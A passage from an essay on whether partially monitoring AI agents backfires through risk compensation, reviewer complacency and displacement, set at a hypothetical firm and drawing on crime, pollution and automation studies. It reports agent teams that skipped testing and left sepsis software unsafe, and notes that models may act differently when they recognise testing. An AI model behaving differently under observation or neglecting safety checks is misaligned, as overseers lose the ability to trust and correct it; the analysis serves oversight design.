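An increase in risk-taking as large as the highest seat-belt figure would remove about 30% of the monitor's benefit. The roof experiment produced an increase above 47%, which is enough to cancel the benefit of a monitor that prevents 32% of the harm. However, the experiment measured behaviour, not injuries, and real guardrails and harnesses may prevent much more than 32% of the harm. If they prevented 80%, workers would have to expose themselves to five times as much danger to cancel the benefit.

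Partial offsets therefore seem fairly common. Complete offsets are less common, and measures rarely leave people less safe than before. That is reassuring for Ostrey, but less so for a firm with lower coverage. If a monitor covered only 10% of expected harm, a 9% rise in exposure would cancel its benefit, and two of the seat-belt estimates in the table exceed 9%.

Ostrey could also be in trouble if its managers misunderstand what the monitor covers. Suppose they would trade 30% of any safety gain for more useful agents. If they know that monitoring removes 32 units of harm, they will give back 9.6 units, and harm will rise from 68 to 77.6. If they rely on activity coverage, they will believe that monitoring has reduced harm by 64 units, to 36, and will be willing to give back 19.2. They would then increase exposure by 53%, expecting harm to rise from 36 to 55.2. But harm is really 68, so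 this ordinary amount of compensation would raise it to 104, more than the 100 units there would be without monitoring.

### A manager deciding how much access to give

Vrolix's summary of the four conditions Hedlund proposed is that people are unlikely to compensate for a safety measure if they do not notice it, if it does not affect them, if they have no motive to change their behaviour or if someone else tightly controls what they do. Suppose Ostrey's head of operations is deciding whether the unmonitored office assistant may send emails without a person's approval.

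The head of operations will notice the monitoring if the head of IT reports each month that there were no alerts. An employee who has installed their own agent may never hear about the monitoring, and so can't respond to it.

Whether the monitoring affects the head of operations depends on what they believe about it. The monitoring does not protect the office assistant, but Hedlund's condition includes changes in perceived danger. A report that "our agents are monitored" could make the decision feel safer to the head of operations, but a report that names the two monitored channels would give them no reason to feel safer about the office assistant.

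Firms have a strong motive to let an assistant act without waiting for approval, because it saves staff time. Many are already making this kind of change, according to the survey Zorz describes.

Freedom to respond varies more between firms. If the head of operations can change the permission without anyone else's approval, all four conditions may hold. If the security team must first review the office assistant's own risks and approve the change, a feeling of safety is less likely to decide the outcome. Ostrey can change this condition more easily than the others, since it would be odd to deliberately hide the monitor or make agents less useful.

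These conditions help predict whether people will compensate, but not by how much. Vrolix also describes research suggesting that drivers compensate more for measures that prevent crashes than for those that reduce injuries, partly because drivers can feel the difference when they use better brakes. A monitor that blocks harmful actions also prevents accidents, but a manager usually learns about it from reports. The manager's response may therefore be weaker, or just slower, than a driver's response to ABS.

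### Missing evidence on computer security and AI agents

There is much less evidence on whether people behave less carefully when software protects their computers, and there seems to be none on whether firms that monitor agents give them wider permissions. Existing surveys cannot provide this evidence. Zorz reports that agents' authority is growing, but it may be growing just as fast at firms with no monitoring, because agents have become more capable and managers want to use them.

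Comparing monitored firms with unmonitored ones would also not be enough to show that monitoring leads firms to take more risk. A firm whose agents can move money has more reason to monitor them than a firm whose agents summarise the news, so monitored agents would tend to have wider permissions even if monitoring had changed nobody's behaviour. Cohen and Einav could not simply compare belt use with deaths for the same reason. The problem also arises with antivirus software, since people who often download unfamiliar programs have more reason to install it.

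A better study would compare agents' permissions before and after monitoring began at firms that adopted it because a customer or regulator required it. A large company could also follow the Munich researchers by introducing monitoring in randomly chosen teams first. If managers in those teams gave agents more access than managers elsewhere did, monitoring would be the likely cause. The company would need to include permissions in unmonitored channels, where extra access does the most damage.

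### AI developers that trade safety for performance

There is more theory about the companies that build AI systems. In a 2022 working paper, Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe modelled developers that must choose between safety and performance. Modeling Cooperation, a research group that worked with Trager on an interactive version of the model, explains how competition can use up the benefit of a safety breakthrough.

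Suppose a developer will accept a 2% chance of disaster. Its current system carries that risk, and a more powerful one would carry a 4% risk. A breakthrough then halves both risks. If the developer keeps its current system, the risk falls to 1%. But if it fears that a rival will overtake it, it may release the more powerful system, which brings the risk back to 2%. In the model, competition can cancel the whole benefit in this way. It can even raise the total risk above its original level, but only under restrictive assumptions that Modeling Cooperation considers highly unlikely to hold in practice.

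The result changes when developers have already pushed performance as far as they practically can. They have no more powerful system to switch to, so a safety improvement reduces risk. Small safety improvements may therefore help more with reckless developers, who are already at that limit, than with moderately careful ones, who can still take more risk. For careful developers, only a large improvement is certain to make the outcome safer.

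*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) models a related trade-off, in which developers divide resources such as computing power between safety and performance. The parameter θ measures how much harder safety becomes to achieve as performance improves. If θ is 0.5, a 10% improvement in performance reduces safety by about 5% unless the developer devotes more resources to safety. If θ is zero, improving performance does not make safety harder to achieve.

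These models show how compensation could happen, but they do not measure it in real companies. *Information in risky technology races*, a summary of related work, warns against relying too heavily on any one model, including its own, and recommends testing the assumptions. The most important assumption here is that developers can turn extra safety into an advantage over their rivals. That is less likely if customers will not buy an unsafe product however well it performs. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* gives the example of self-driving cars, which need both high performance and high safety to sell.

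The idea of a performance limit also applies to Ostrey. Staff-installed agents can usually reach everything their users can, so if Ostrey began to monitor them, staff could not widen the agents' access much in response, though they could still give the agents more work. Permissions in customer chat could be widened more, but the monitor there would stop 80% of any harm this added.

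## Automation complacency: whether people check less when software is watching

A monitor can change people's behaviour even if nobody gives the agents more work or wider access. Automation complacency means checking less because an automated system appears to be doing the checking. Automation bias, which is closely related, means letting an automated system's output replace one's own judgement.

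Suppose an Ostrey employee approves refunds that the customer-chat agent proposes. It is complacency if the employee stops reading refunds that the monitor has not flagged. It is automation bias if they see that a receipt belongs to a different traveller but approve the refund anyway because the monitor marked it safe. Raising the agent's refund limit from £50 to £500 because a monitor is running would be risk compensation. Complacency and automation bias don't change the agent's work or permissions, but they lead people to stop fewer of its harmful actions.

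Checking less is sometimes sensible. If one refund in 1,000 is fraudulent and a monitor stops 80% of the fraud, about one in 5,000 of the remaining refunds is fraudulent. An employee checking them would have to read five times as many to find one case of fraud, and might be more useful doing other work. Complacency becomes a problem when people check less than the remaining risk warrants.

### The 1993 flight-simulator experiments

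*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence of how complacency affects performance. Across two experiments, 40 people used a flight simulation on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. In the main experiment, participants had to keep a moving target centred by hand, manage fuel and watch a set of gauges for malfunctions. An automated routine handled the gauges, so participants had to step in only when it missed a malfunction.

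For some participants, the routine caught a constant share of malfunctions, either 87.5% or about 56%. For others, it alternated between those levels every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine were much worse at noticing its failures than people with the alternating one. Overall, they detected about 33% of the failures, compared with about 82% for the other group. When watching the gauges was their only task, people detected failures very efficiently with either kind of routine.

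The experiments compared two kinds of automation, so these figures do not show whether people would have done better with none. As a rough estimate, a routine that catches 87.5% of malfunctions and a complacent person who catches a third of the rest would together catch about 92%, which few people could match alone while doing two other jobs. With the 56% routine, the total is only about 71%, and an attentive person working alone might beat that. Complacency is therefore most likely to make automation worse than none when the automation is weak and the person would otherwise have checked well.

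The effect does not appear in every experiment. In an earlier air-traffic control simulation, when a computer aid missed conflicts between aircraft, people noticed them at least as efficiently as they did without the aid.

Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the research in 2010, in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*. They concluded that complacency occurs when other tasks compete for a person's attention, that it affects both experts and novices, and that simple practice does not overcome it. Automation bias also affects both groups, whether people work alone or in teams, and training and instructions do not reliably prevent it. They explain both problems mainly through attention. People with several things to do look less at the task a machine seems to be handling, and sometimes look at it without taking in what they see.

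This matters for AI agents because their supervisors usually have other work. A security analyst whose only task is reading alerts resembles the participants who only watched the gauges, but a developer who approves an agent's commands while writing an email is closer to those who missed most of the failures.

### How developers check coding agents

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) gives the most detailed account of how people review agents' work. It is based on interviews in July and August 2025 with 17 experienced developers, 12 of them from the same large technology company. The developers put a good deal of effort into controlling agents before the work began, by writing instructions, agreeing plans and dividing tasks into small pieces. They rarely watched an agent while it worked and did most of their checking afterwards.

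The developers used four shortcuts in that later review. They treated the agent's plan as a reliable account of what it had done, took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, skimmed summaries and changes for anything odd, and trusted the agent on subjects they did not know. One developer had shipped a feature in a programming language they had not known a month earlier. They had read every line and thought the code "looked legit".

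Of these shortcuts, relying on tests is the most like relying on a partial monitor. A test checks only the behaviour it was written to check, so code can pass every test and still contain a security flaw. A developer who reads the test results instead of the code skips a review that could have found problems the tests don't cover. Several of the developers recognised this and said the shortcut was only as good as the tests.

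Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as a necessary way to cope with more output than anyone can read. The developers did not use them everywhere. One developer read and approved every line of code that would join a larger system, while others let agents work freely on prototypes. The developers also had less need to monitor agents live because they assigned them small tasks. The interviews cannot show whether these developers checked less than they would have without tests, or how many errors they missed as a result.

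Records of real use also show that users still pay some attention to what agents do. *SWE-chat* (2026) analyses sessions with coding agents, including Anthropic's Claude Code, and finds that users interrupted Claude Code in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns and pushed back after about 46% of their prompts, usually by asking for a correction. This is good evidence that people look at results, but weaker evidence that they catch unsafe actions, since a user can object to a badly placed button and never notice that the agent has copied a password into a public file.

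Experience seems to change how people supervise. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers millions of interactions with its models. Anthropic found that new users let Claude Code act without approving each step in roughly 20% of sessions, and that this share rises to over 40% with experience. But experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving every action to stepping in when something looks wrong.

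That interpretation is plausible, but a mixture of better judgement and complacency could produce the same figures. Users have to notice a problem to interrupt, so the interruption rate does not measure how many problems they missed. Claude Code initially asked users to approve each action, so some of the rise in automatic approval may also come from people changing a default they never liked.

### How many dangerous commands people catch

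A better measure is to plant a known danger and count how many people stop it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes such a test with 1,053 paid professional testers. Each worked on code in an environment built for the study. Partway through, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured.

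Only 143 of them, or 13.6%, refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode, an automated check that blocks risky actions without asking the user about every step, blocked 89% of the same commands.

The falling rate fits what people often call approval fatigue, in which users who see repeated harmless requests learn to click without reading. This differs somewhat from the complacency in the 1993 experiments, because no separate monitor was checking the commands. Some of the fall may also reflect which testers were left rather than fatigue, if those who clicked quickly were more likely to reach the fiftieth prompt. People may also take more care with their own files than with a test environment.

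Anthropic published these results to justify making auto mode the default, so it had an interest in finding that manual approval works badly. Still, figures from ordinary use support the same conclusion. Users approve 97% of permission prompts, though most of those commands are presumably safe. But they reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, so they can be critical when there is less to read and more to decide.

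The results also indicate that users would lose very little protection if they became completely complacent about commands that auto mode checks. Auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers refused only 6 that auto mode allowed. Using both would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 commands, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for auto mode alone.

The loss could be greater where the software does not check. The software developer Simon Willison accepts that constant approval requests do not produce safe behaviour, but notes that auto mode still missed 11% of the dangerous commands. A user who thinks auto mode catches everything may pay no attention to the commands it misses, or to agents in other products.

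Users may not know which actions an agent will ask them to approve. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) examines five commercial agents and describes a case in which Claude approved the creation of an email draft without notifying the user, who had selected "Needs approval". A draft is fairly harmless, but a user with that setting may reasonably assume they personally approved everything the agent did.

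### The argument that agents push people out of oversight

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that the problem gets worse with time because "oversight degrades the overseer". Someone using an agent has to pursue their own goal while judging whether each of the agent's steps is safe. The agent produces plans, explanations and tool calls faster than anyone can read them, and regularly asks for permission to continue. The user stops examining the requests, loses track of what the agent is doing and becomes less able to take over when something goes wrong.

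Over time, the user may also lose the skills needed to recognise a mistake. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this in 1983 as an "irony of automation", because the better a machine does a job, the less practice its operator gets at dealing with its failures. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that if developers use people's approvals to train later agents, the approvals of inattentive users may reinforce bad behaviour.

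Unlike a complacent reviewer, who can resume checking after an alarming incident, a reviewer who no longer understands the code can't check it even if they want to.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* is a position paper and reports no new measurements. Some of its evidence on agents comes from the interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues, but Samir Passi co-wrote both papers, so neither is independent support for the other. Much of the rest of its evidence concerns chatbots or older kinds of automation. The higher interruption rate among experienced Claude Code users suggests that people can also get better at supervising an agent, at least in some ways. Mitchell and colleagues think human oversight can be improved. They want developers to add pauses at important decisions, and employers to rotate reviewers, teach them to recognise fatigue and keep their skills in use.

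### Rules that require a person to oversee the system

In 2022 the technology-policy scholar Ben Green applied similar evidence to government. He surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee the algorithms that public bodies use, for example to decide who receives a benefit. He argued that people generally cannot provide the oversight these policies require, because they follow bad advice, reject good advice and struggle to tell the two apart. He also argued that the policies still make flawed algorithms seem acceptable. An agency can answer criticism of its software by pointing to the official who makes the final decision, and the official then takes the blame for errors they had little chance of preventing.

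In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* describes a hypothetical medical program that diagnoses 90% of patients correctly, compared with 80% for doctors alone. A doctor who reviews 100 of the program's diagnoses has 10 errors to find among 90 correct answers. If the doctor corrects 5 errors but wrongly changes 6 correct answers, accuracy falls to 89%. Patients may still trust the reviewed diagnoses more. The article reports growing evidence that people feel more comfortable with AI in high-risk settings when a person is involved, even though that person often does not improve accuracy.

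This supports Green's claim about reassurance better than his claim about adoption. The studies In-Mind describes are mostly about members of the public and people affected by decisions, so they don't show that an agency would have abandoned a faulty algorithm if no rule had allowed it to add a human reviewer. If the agency would have used the algorithm anyway, even a poor reviewer might prevent some harm. The same question mattered for Ostrey's board, which might have approved some agents only because the firm could monitor them.

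One reply to Green is that poor oversight is a reason to improve it. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) acknowledges his concern that oversight can merely legitimise imperfect systems, and examines when oversight works. The overseer needs enough power to change what the system does, enough information to judge it, the self-control to act on that judgement, and suitable intentions. A tired developer clicking through permission prompts has the power but may lack the information and the attention. The EU institutions' data protection supervisor (EDPS, 2025) also discusses flawed assumptions about human oversight of automated decisions.

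Another reply is that a person in the process can do useful things besides catching errors. As In-Mind notes, a patient may want to ask someone to explain a diagnosis or reconsider it. This helps only if the doctor understands the diagnosis and has the authority to change it.

Green wanted agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, to produce evidence that their planned form of oversight works, and to submit both to public review before they begin. He did not propose removing people from these decisions. A firm could ask for similar evidence that oversight works before it relies on a monitor.

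### Whether trust spreads to channels with no monitor

Most of this evidence concerns people who check less where a machine is helping them. For partial monitoring to do net harm through complacency, people usually have to check less in places the monitor doesn't cover. At Ostrey, for example, staff would have to read the office assistant's emails less carefully because a monitor watches customer chat.

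If the attention explanation is right, partial monitoring might instead improve checking in the unmonitored channels. In the 1993 experiment, the routine covered the gauges, and participants did the tasks competing for their attention by hand. Similarly, an employee who knows that software is watching customer chat should have more attention left for the office assistant.

But people may not keep track of which parts of a system deserve their trust. In *System-Wide versus Component-Specific Trust Using Multiple Aids* (2010), David Keller and Stephen Rice had people steer in a flight simulation while watching several gauges, each with its own automated aid. Some aids were perfectly reliable and others were not. Participants treated the perfect aids much like the unreliable ones, which suggests that they judged the system as a whole.

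This shows that trust can spread between components, but it only partly supports the argument. Every gauge in the comparison had an aid, whereas Ostrey's office assistant has no monitor. The experiment also showed distrust spreading from bad aids to a good one, and confidence in a good aid may not spread as easily. If it does not, a few visible failures by the customer-chat monitor could make Ostrey's staff more careful with everything else.

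Spillover seems more likely when staff can't easily tell which agents are monitored. If one screen shows all of Ostrey's agents under a green "monitored" label, staff may assume the label covers the office assistant. They are less likely to make that mistake if the two agents are in separate products and only one displays the label.

No experiment appears to have tested directly whether monitoring one AI agent makes people check another less. A firm could do so by giving staff two agents, planting the same number of errors in each agent's work, and monitoring only one agent for a randomly chosen half of the staff. If that half found fewer of the unmonitored agent's errors than the other staff did, trust in the monitored agent would have spread to the unmonitored one. If they found more, the monitor would have freed their attention for the unmonitored agent. Telling some staff exactly what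 the monitor covers would show whether accurate information prevents the drop in checking.

### How much checking there is to lose

Ostrey has no reviewers for its staff-installed agents, though the employee who installed an agent may read its work. If nobody does, there is no checking for complacency to reduce, so it cannot add to the 35 units of harm that these agents cause.

The office assistant is different, because staff read some of its emails before they go out. Its 25 units are the harm that remains after those checks. If staff stop checking entirely, the increase depends on how much harm they had been preventing:

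| Share of the office assistant's harm that staff had been stopping | Harm from the office assistant if they stop checking | Total harm at Ostrey with monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| 13.6% | 29 | 72 |
| 40% | 42 | 85 |
| 56% | 57 | 100 |
| 80% | 125 | 168 |

The first row uses the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers refused. If Ostrey's staff do no better than that, the firm would still be much safer with its monitor than without it, even if staff stopped checking the office assistant altogether. Complacency cancels the benefit only if staff had been stopping at least 56% of the harm.

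If staff had been catching 80% of the office assistant's harm, that share would only have to fall to about 54% to bring the total back to 100 units. The evidence that people supervise agents badly therefore weakens the case that complacency makes partial monitoring worse than none. The case is strongest in workplaces with careful reviewers, where more additional harm would get through if they relied on a monitor that does not cover what they review.

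### Reduced checking in teams of agents

AI agents can also check less when they work alongside others. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one project manager and eight programmers, all running the same model. One task was to build software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose how much safety to give up.

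Teams of agents built software that caught fewer sepsis cases than software built by single agents. The gap in the share of cases caught was about 59 percentage points with Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, about 35 points with two other models, and 5 points or less with the remaining two. On a second task, building a news recommender that should avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A firm could not have predicted a team's behaviour from how well the same model performed alone.

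Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished software on real data, to discover that it was missing patients, or to try to fix the problem once they had discovered it. Many kept to their own part of the program. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility, a term from research on bystanders who do not help in an emergency when others are present.

To see how much these differences mattered, the researchers compared teams and single agents after accounting for whether each run included testing, discovery and an attempted fix. On the sepsis task, single agents scored 24 points higher on average across the models. Accounting for the three behaviours reduced the gap to about 4 points, so they explained 84% of it. On the recommender task, the link was much less clear and was consistent for only one model.

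These figures come from another model's reading of the transcripts. That model had access to each run's outcome, although it had to support every judgement with a quotation. All the agents were versions of Claude, so other companies' models may behave differently.

Adding reviewers did not reliably help, even when they were told to look for safety problems in the system as a whole. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write a safety specification and to make one agent responsible for the safety of the finished software, with authority to change any part of it.

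The resemblance to human complacency is limited, because trust in a monitor did not cause the team's agents to relax. They may simply have followed instructions that gave each agent one part of the job. But the results are a reason not to count on agents to make up for checks that people don't do. If Ostrey's staff assume that the agents will notice problems in one another's work, and each agent keeps to its own task, a harmful action may pass through several agents without any person or agent examining it.

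## Displacement: whether activity moves to where nobody is watching

Displacement happens when monitoring causes activity to move from monitored channels to unmonitored ones. For example, a developer at Ostrey might install a private agent to avoid the monitor on the coding tool. If the developer would have installed it anyway because it writes better code, that is not displacement. Displacement also differs from people checking less, which lets more harm through but leaves the work in the same place.

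Monitoring can also have the opposite effect and improve behaviour in places it does not cover. Criminologists call this "diffusion of benefits". For instance, Ostrey's staff might take more care with all of the firm's agents because they are unsure which ones it monitors.

### Why effort follows measurement

In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, the economists Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) explain how measuring one task can draw effort away from another. They begin with a dispute over whether to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to neglect things that tests don't measure, such as curiosity and creative thinking.

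In the simplest version of the model, a worker divides their effort between two tasks, and the employer can measure the results of only one. The employer pays

wage = β + α × measured result,

where β is fixed pay and α is the bonus for each unit of the measured result. Only total effort tires the worker, so an extra hour costs them the same on either task. If α is above zero, the extra hour always earns more on the measured task, and the worker abandons the other one. If α is zero, the worker has no reason to prefer either task and will divide the time as the employer asks. Holmstrom and Milgrom also assume that people will do a certain amount of work without a bonus. If the unmeasured task is essential, the employer therefore does best to pay a fixed wage with no bonus at all.

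Suppose an Ostrey manager spends five hours a week checking customer chat and five checking the office assistant. The firm then offers a bonus for keeping alerts in customer chat low. The model predicts that the manager will spend all ten hours on customer chat, which accounts for 10 units of expected harm, and none on the office assistant, which accounts for 25.

The prediction changes if the tasks help each other. In a more general version of the model, the best bonus rate is

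B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂ ÷ C₂₂,

divided by an adjustment for the worker's dislike of uncertain pay. B₁ and B₂ are what the employer gains from slightly more effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks. C₁₂ is how much work on one task raises the cost of extra work on the other, and C₂₂ is how quickly the unmeasured task becomes more costly as the worker does more of it. When the tasks compete for effort, C₁₂ is positive and the best bonus is smaller. When one task makes the other easier, C₁₂ is negative and the best bonus is larger. A manager who learns to recognise fraud in customer chat, for example, may find it easier to recognise in emails.

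The distortion comes from tying rewards to what is measured. If Ostrey monitors customer chat but nobody's pay or reputation depends on the results, the manager has no reason to neglect the office assistant. The firm could also put different people in charge of customer chat and the office assistant, since Holmstrom and Milgrom find that employers should separate easy-to-measure tasks from hard-to-measure ones.

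### Air monitors that ran one day in six

Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, studied air quality monitoring that followed a public schedule. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limits fine particles in the air, and a county that exceeds the limits faces costly restrictions on its factories. Many monitoring sites took a sample only every sixth day, on dates the EPA published in advance. This cost about $21,000 a year per site, compared with $41,000 for daily sampling.

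The ground monitors recorded nothing on the other five days, so Zou used satellite readings of how much sunlight the particles scattered and absorbed. The data covered 1,193 sites from 2001 to 2013. Few other influences on pollution follow a six-day cycle, so the monitoring schedule is the likely cause of any regular difference between monitored and unmonitored days.

Particle levels were 1.6% higher on unmonitored days, about the same as the average difference between weekdays and weekends. The gap exceeded 7% when the county's average for the previous month had been above the annual limit, and it was close to zero when the air had recently been clean. There was no gap around sites that sampled every day, and the gap disappeared where a site closed.

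Local governments may have helped coordinate the reductions. When they expect bad air, they issue public warnings and ask people to drive less and save energy. These warnings were 10% more likely to begin on monitored days. But Zou estimates that the schedule influenced only about 100 of 6,232 warnings, so the warnings are unlikely to explain the whole gap.

The gap in pollution between monitored and unmonitored days came mainly from cleaner air on monitored days. When a monitoring site closed, pollution rose on the days when it would have taken samples and hardly changed on the others. Polluters therefore seem to have cut pollution briefly on monitored days, without moving much activity to unmonitored ones.

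The official average was misleading even though the air had not become worse. Suppose a county's air has 15.5 micrograms of particles per cubic metre on unmonitored days and, because of a lasting 7% gap, 14.5 on monitored days. The true average is 15.3, above the annual limit of 15 that applied at the time, but the official average is 14.5. Residents breathe slightly cleaner air than they would without monitoring, but the county avoids restrictions that might have reduced pollution much more.

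More frequent sampling seems to reduce the problem. Sites that sampled every third day had a gap of less than 0.3%, which was not statistically significant, although Zou found a gap at such sites far from any daily monitor.

### Monitors that stopped on bad days

An organisation that runs its own monitor may be able to stop the monitor instead of moving the activity. State and local governments in the US run the monitors used to determine whether their air meets federal limits. Each monitor can typically miss up to 25% of its required readings in a quarter.

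Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, tested whether pollution readings were more likely to be missing when governments expected dirty air, using public pollution alerts as evidence of that expectation. They began with a monitor on the roof of a Jersey City firehouse. The monitor stopped for 13 days in September 2013, while lane closures at the nearby George Washington Bridge were causing severe traffic jams. The EPA blamed an equipment malfunction, but across 21 alerts from 2007 to 2014, the monitor was about a third less likely to collect data on alert days than at other times.

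The researchers then tested 1,359 monitors and found clusters with similar patterns in 14 metropolitan areas. Monitors in counties that already exceeded federal limits were more likely to look suspicious. Using readings from nearby monitors, the researchers estimated that particle levels exceeded 15 micrograms on 23% of the suspicious monitors' days with missing readings.

EPA officials suggested that agencies might have an innocent reason for taking monitors offline: maintenance to prepare for a pollution episode. Mu and colleagues reply that such maintenance would have made the monitors miss the peaks. The pattern cannot prove intent at any one site, but missing readings on dirty days make the official average too low whatever the reason.

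The same risk exists when a team that runs AI agents can also pause the agents' logs. Ostrey could check for it by comparing gaps in the coding tool's log with the dates of risky work, such as changes to the payment system. The comparison would require a separate record of when that work took place.

### How often crime moves

Crime prevention provides much more evidence on how often activity moves. Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that make particular crimes harder to commit. Many evaluations looked for several kinds of displacement, because an offender can change the place, time, target or method, or turn to a different crime. Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement* gives the results for each kind:

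| What might change | Times examined | Displacement observed | Diffusion of benefits observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 272 | 23% | 37% |
| Type of crime | 140 | 26% | 16% |
| Target | 80 | 33% | 24% |
| Method | 49 | 22% | 12% |
| Time | 31 | 36% | 16% |
| All kinds | 572 | 26% | 27% |

Displacement was about as common as diffusion of benefits. In 13 evaluations with enough data to compare the amounts, any crime that moved elsewhere was, on average, less than the crime prevented.

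These percentages are only a rough guide. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A* explains that reviewers looked for evidence "consistent with" displacement, which is weaker than proof that a measure caused it. Some displacement is also very hard to detect, because offenders may move to an area whose data researchers cannot obtain or switch to crimes that victims seldom report. Ostrey has the same difficulty detecting displacement to its staff-installed agents, because it has no records of what they do.

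Crime often doesn't move elsewhere, because moving takes effort and knowledge. If a local supermarket improves its security, a casual shoplifter is unlikely to travel to a distant one. Career criminals and people with addictions are more likely to look for another opportunity, and they tend to choose places and methods they already know.

Switching AI tools usually takes much less effort than finding a new place to steal from. An employee can open another chatbot in a browser tab, and may already use it at home. Displacement may therefore be more common among office workers than these figures suggest. But most employees are trying to finish a task rather than break a rule, so they have little reason to switch if the monitored tool works well.

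### Hidden trackers and unpredictable checks

People can avoid monitoring more easily when they know what it covers. Lojack is a radio transmitter that owners hide in their cars and police can activate after a theft. In the United States, nothing on the outside showed which cars had one. Thieves could not pick out the unprotected cars, so every car in the area became riskier to steal.

Ayres and Levitt (1998), in *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution*, found that the availability of Lojack car trackers was associated with a sharp fall in car theft and no appreciable change in other crimes. In central cities, every three trackers prevented about one theft a year, according to NBER's *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area* (1997). Buyers received less than 10% of the benefit, because most of the thefts prevented would have been of other people's cars.

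Thieves in Mexico had better information, because Ford installed Lojack in certain new models in four states and its dealers advertised which ones. Gonzalez-Navarro (2013) estimates in *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft* that thefts of the protected cars fell by 48%, or about 119 a year. Thefts of the same models in states without the programme rose by about 22 a year, so 18% of the reduction was displaced. The programme still prevented 97 thefts a year overall. Displacement would have cancelled the benefit only if each displaced theft did about 5.4 times as much harm as each theft prevented.

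*The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources* (Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues, 2019) tested the effect of predictability in an experiment in Rajasthan, India. It randomly assigned police stations to hold drunk-driving checkpoints either at the best location every time or at one of three locations in rotation. Where the police rotated their checkpoints, accidents at night fell by 17% and deaths at night by a quarter. Where they always used the best location, neither figure changed by a statistically significant amount.

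J-PAL's *Deterring Drunk Driving in India* explains that drivers learned where the fixed checkpoints were and took other roads. Rotating the checkpoints did not eliminate displacement. They operated only between 7 and 10 p.m., and daytime accidents rose by nearly 10% where they rotated, probably because some people drank earlier in the day. Banerjee's 2017 registry entry for the trial estimates that half of all checks should take place on roads that originally had less drunk driving, since drivers can easily avoid the police if only the worst road is checked.

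When monitoring is scarce, announcing where it happens can work better than keeping it secret. Lazear (2004), in *Speeding, Tax Fraud, and Teaching to the Test*, argues that police should announce their locations when there are few of them, and keep the locations secret when there are many or when fines are high. Suppose speeding is worth £10 to a driver and the fine is £100. If police secretly cover 5% of roads, the expected fine is £5 and drivers speed everywhere. If police announce where they are, drivers at least obey the limit on those roads. If police secretly cover 20% of roads, the expected fine is £20 and drivers obey the limit everywhere.

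Ostrey could apply this by reviewing randomly chosen sessions in customer chat, the coding tool and the office assistant, and telling staff that any session might be reviewed. This would discourage deliberate misuse only if staff thought the chance of review was high enough to matter. It would not prevent an agent from misreading an instruction, because such mistakes are not deliberate. Ostrey also could not include staff-installed agents in the sample until it found them and connected them to a monitor.

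### Staff, attackers and models

Employees often use AI tools that their employers have not approved, though estimates vary with the question and the population. *Shadow AI in government* (Butler, 2026) reports that 27% of government professionals use unsanctioned AI tools. TechRadar's *'Intentionally hide using AI'* describes research by PagerDuty, a software vendor, in which 66% of office professionals had used AI tools for work even though they thought the tools were not permitted. Some hid this by using personal devices, which most company monitoring would not reach.

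A high rate of unapproved use does not establish displacement, because many employees have no approved tool to leave. HCAMag's *Unsanctioned AI use outpaces employer guidance, data shows* describes a May 2026 survey of 1,020 employees in which 52% said their employer supplied no AI tools or only free, publicly available ones. Help Net Security's *Turns out the C-suite loves shadow AI* reports that employees use unapproved AI because approved tools do not meet their needs or their organisation has not provided a suitable one. Too many restrictions on an approved tool could also push employees away from it, but monitoring alone might not.

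The people who write the rules may be among the most likely to avoid them. The same article reports that 65% of decision-makers use unapproved AI, compared with 31% of other employees. At Ostrey, the head of operations might know exactly which channels the firm monitors and use a private agent for confidential work.

A firm could also measure displacement by monitoring randomly chosen teams, but it would need evidence of unapproved use from outside the monitored tools, such as network traffic or anonymous surveys, just as Zou needed satellite data. Without that evidence, the firm couldn't tell whether activity in a monitored channel fell because staff had cut back on risky work or because they had moved it elsewhere.

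Attackers have a stronger motive than most employees to move elsewhere. If an AI supplier detects an attack and closes the attacker's account, the attacker can try another supplier or run a downloaded model on their own computer, where no supplier reviews the requests. Research on crime suggests that committed offenders are more likely to move than opportunistic ones.

The supplier's monitoring can still help if the attacker moves to a less capable model or loses time rebuilding the attack. If the new model is just as capable, the main loss is that the supplier no longer has records that might help investigators. But without monitoring, nobody would have reviewed those records, so the attacker's move cancels a benefit of monitoring but does not by itself make things worse than having no monitoring.

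AI models may also behave differently when they recognise that someone is testing them, so good behaviour in a test may not continue in ordinary use.

### Where the work goes

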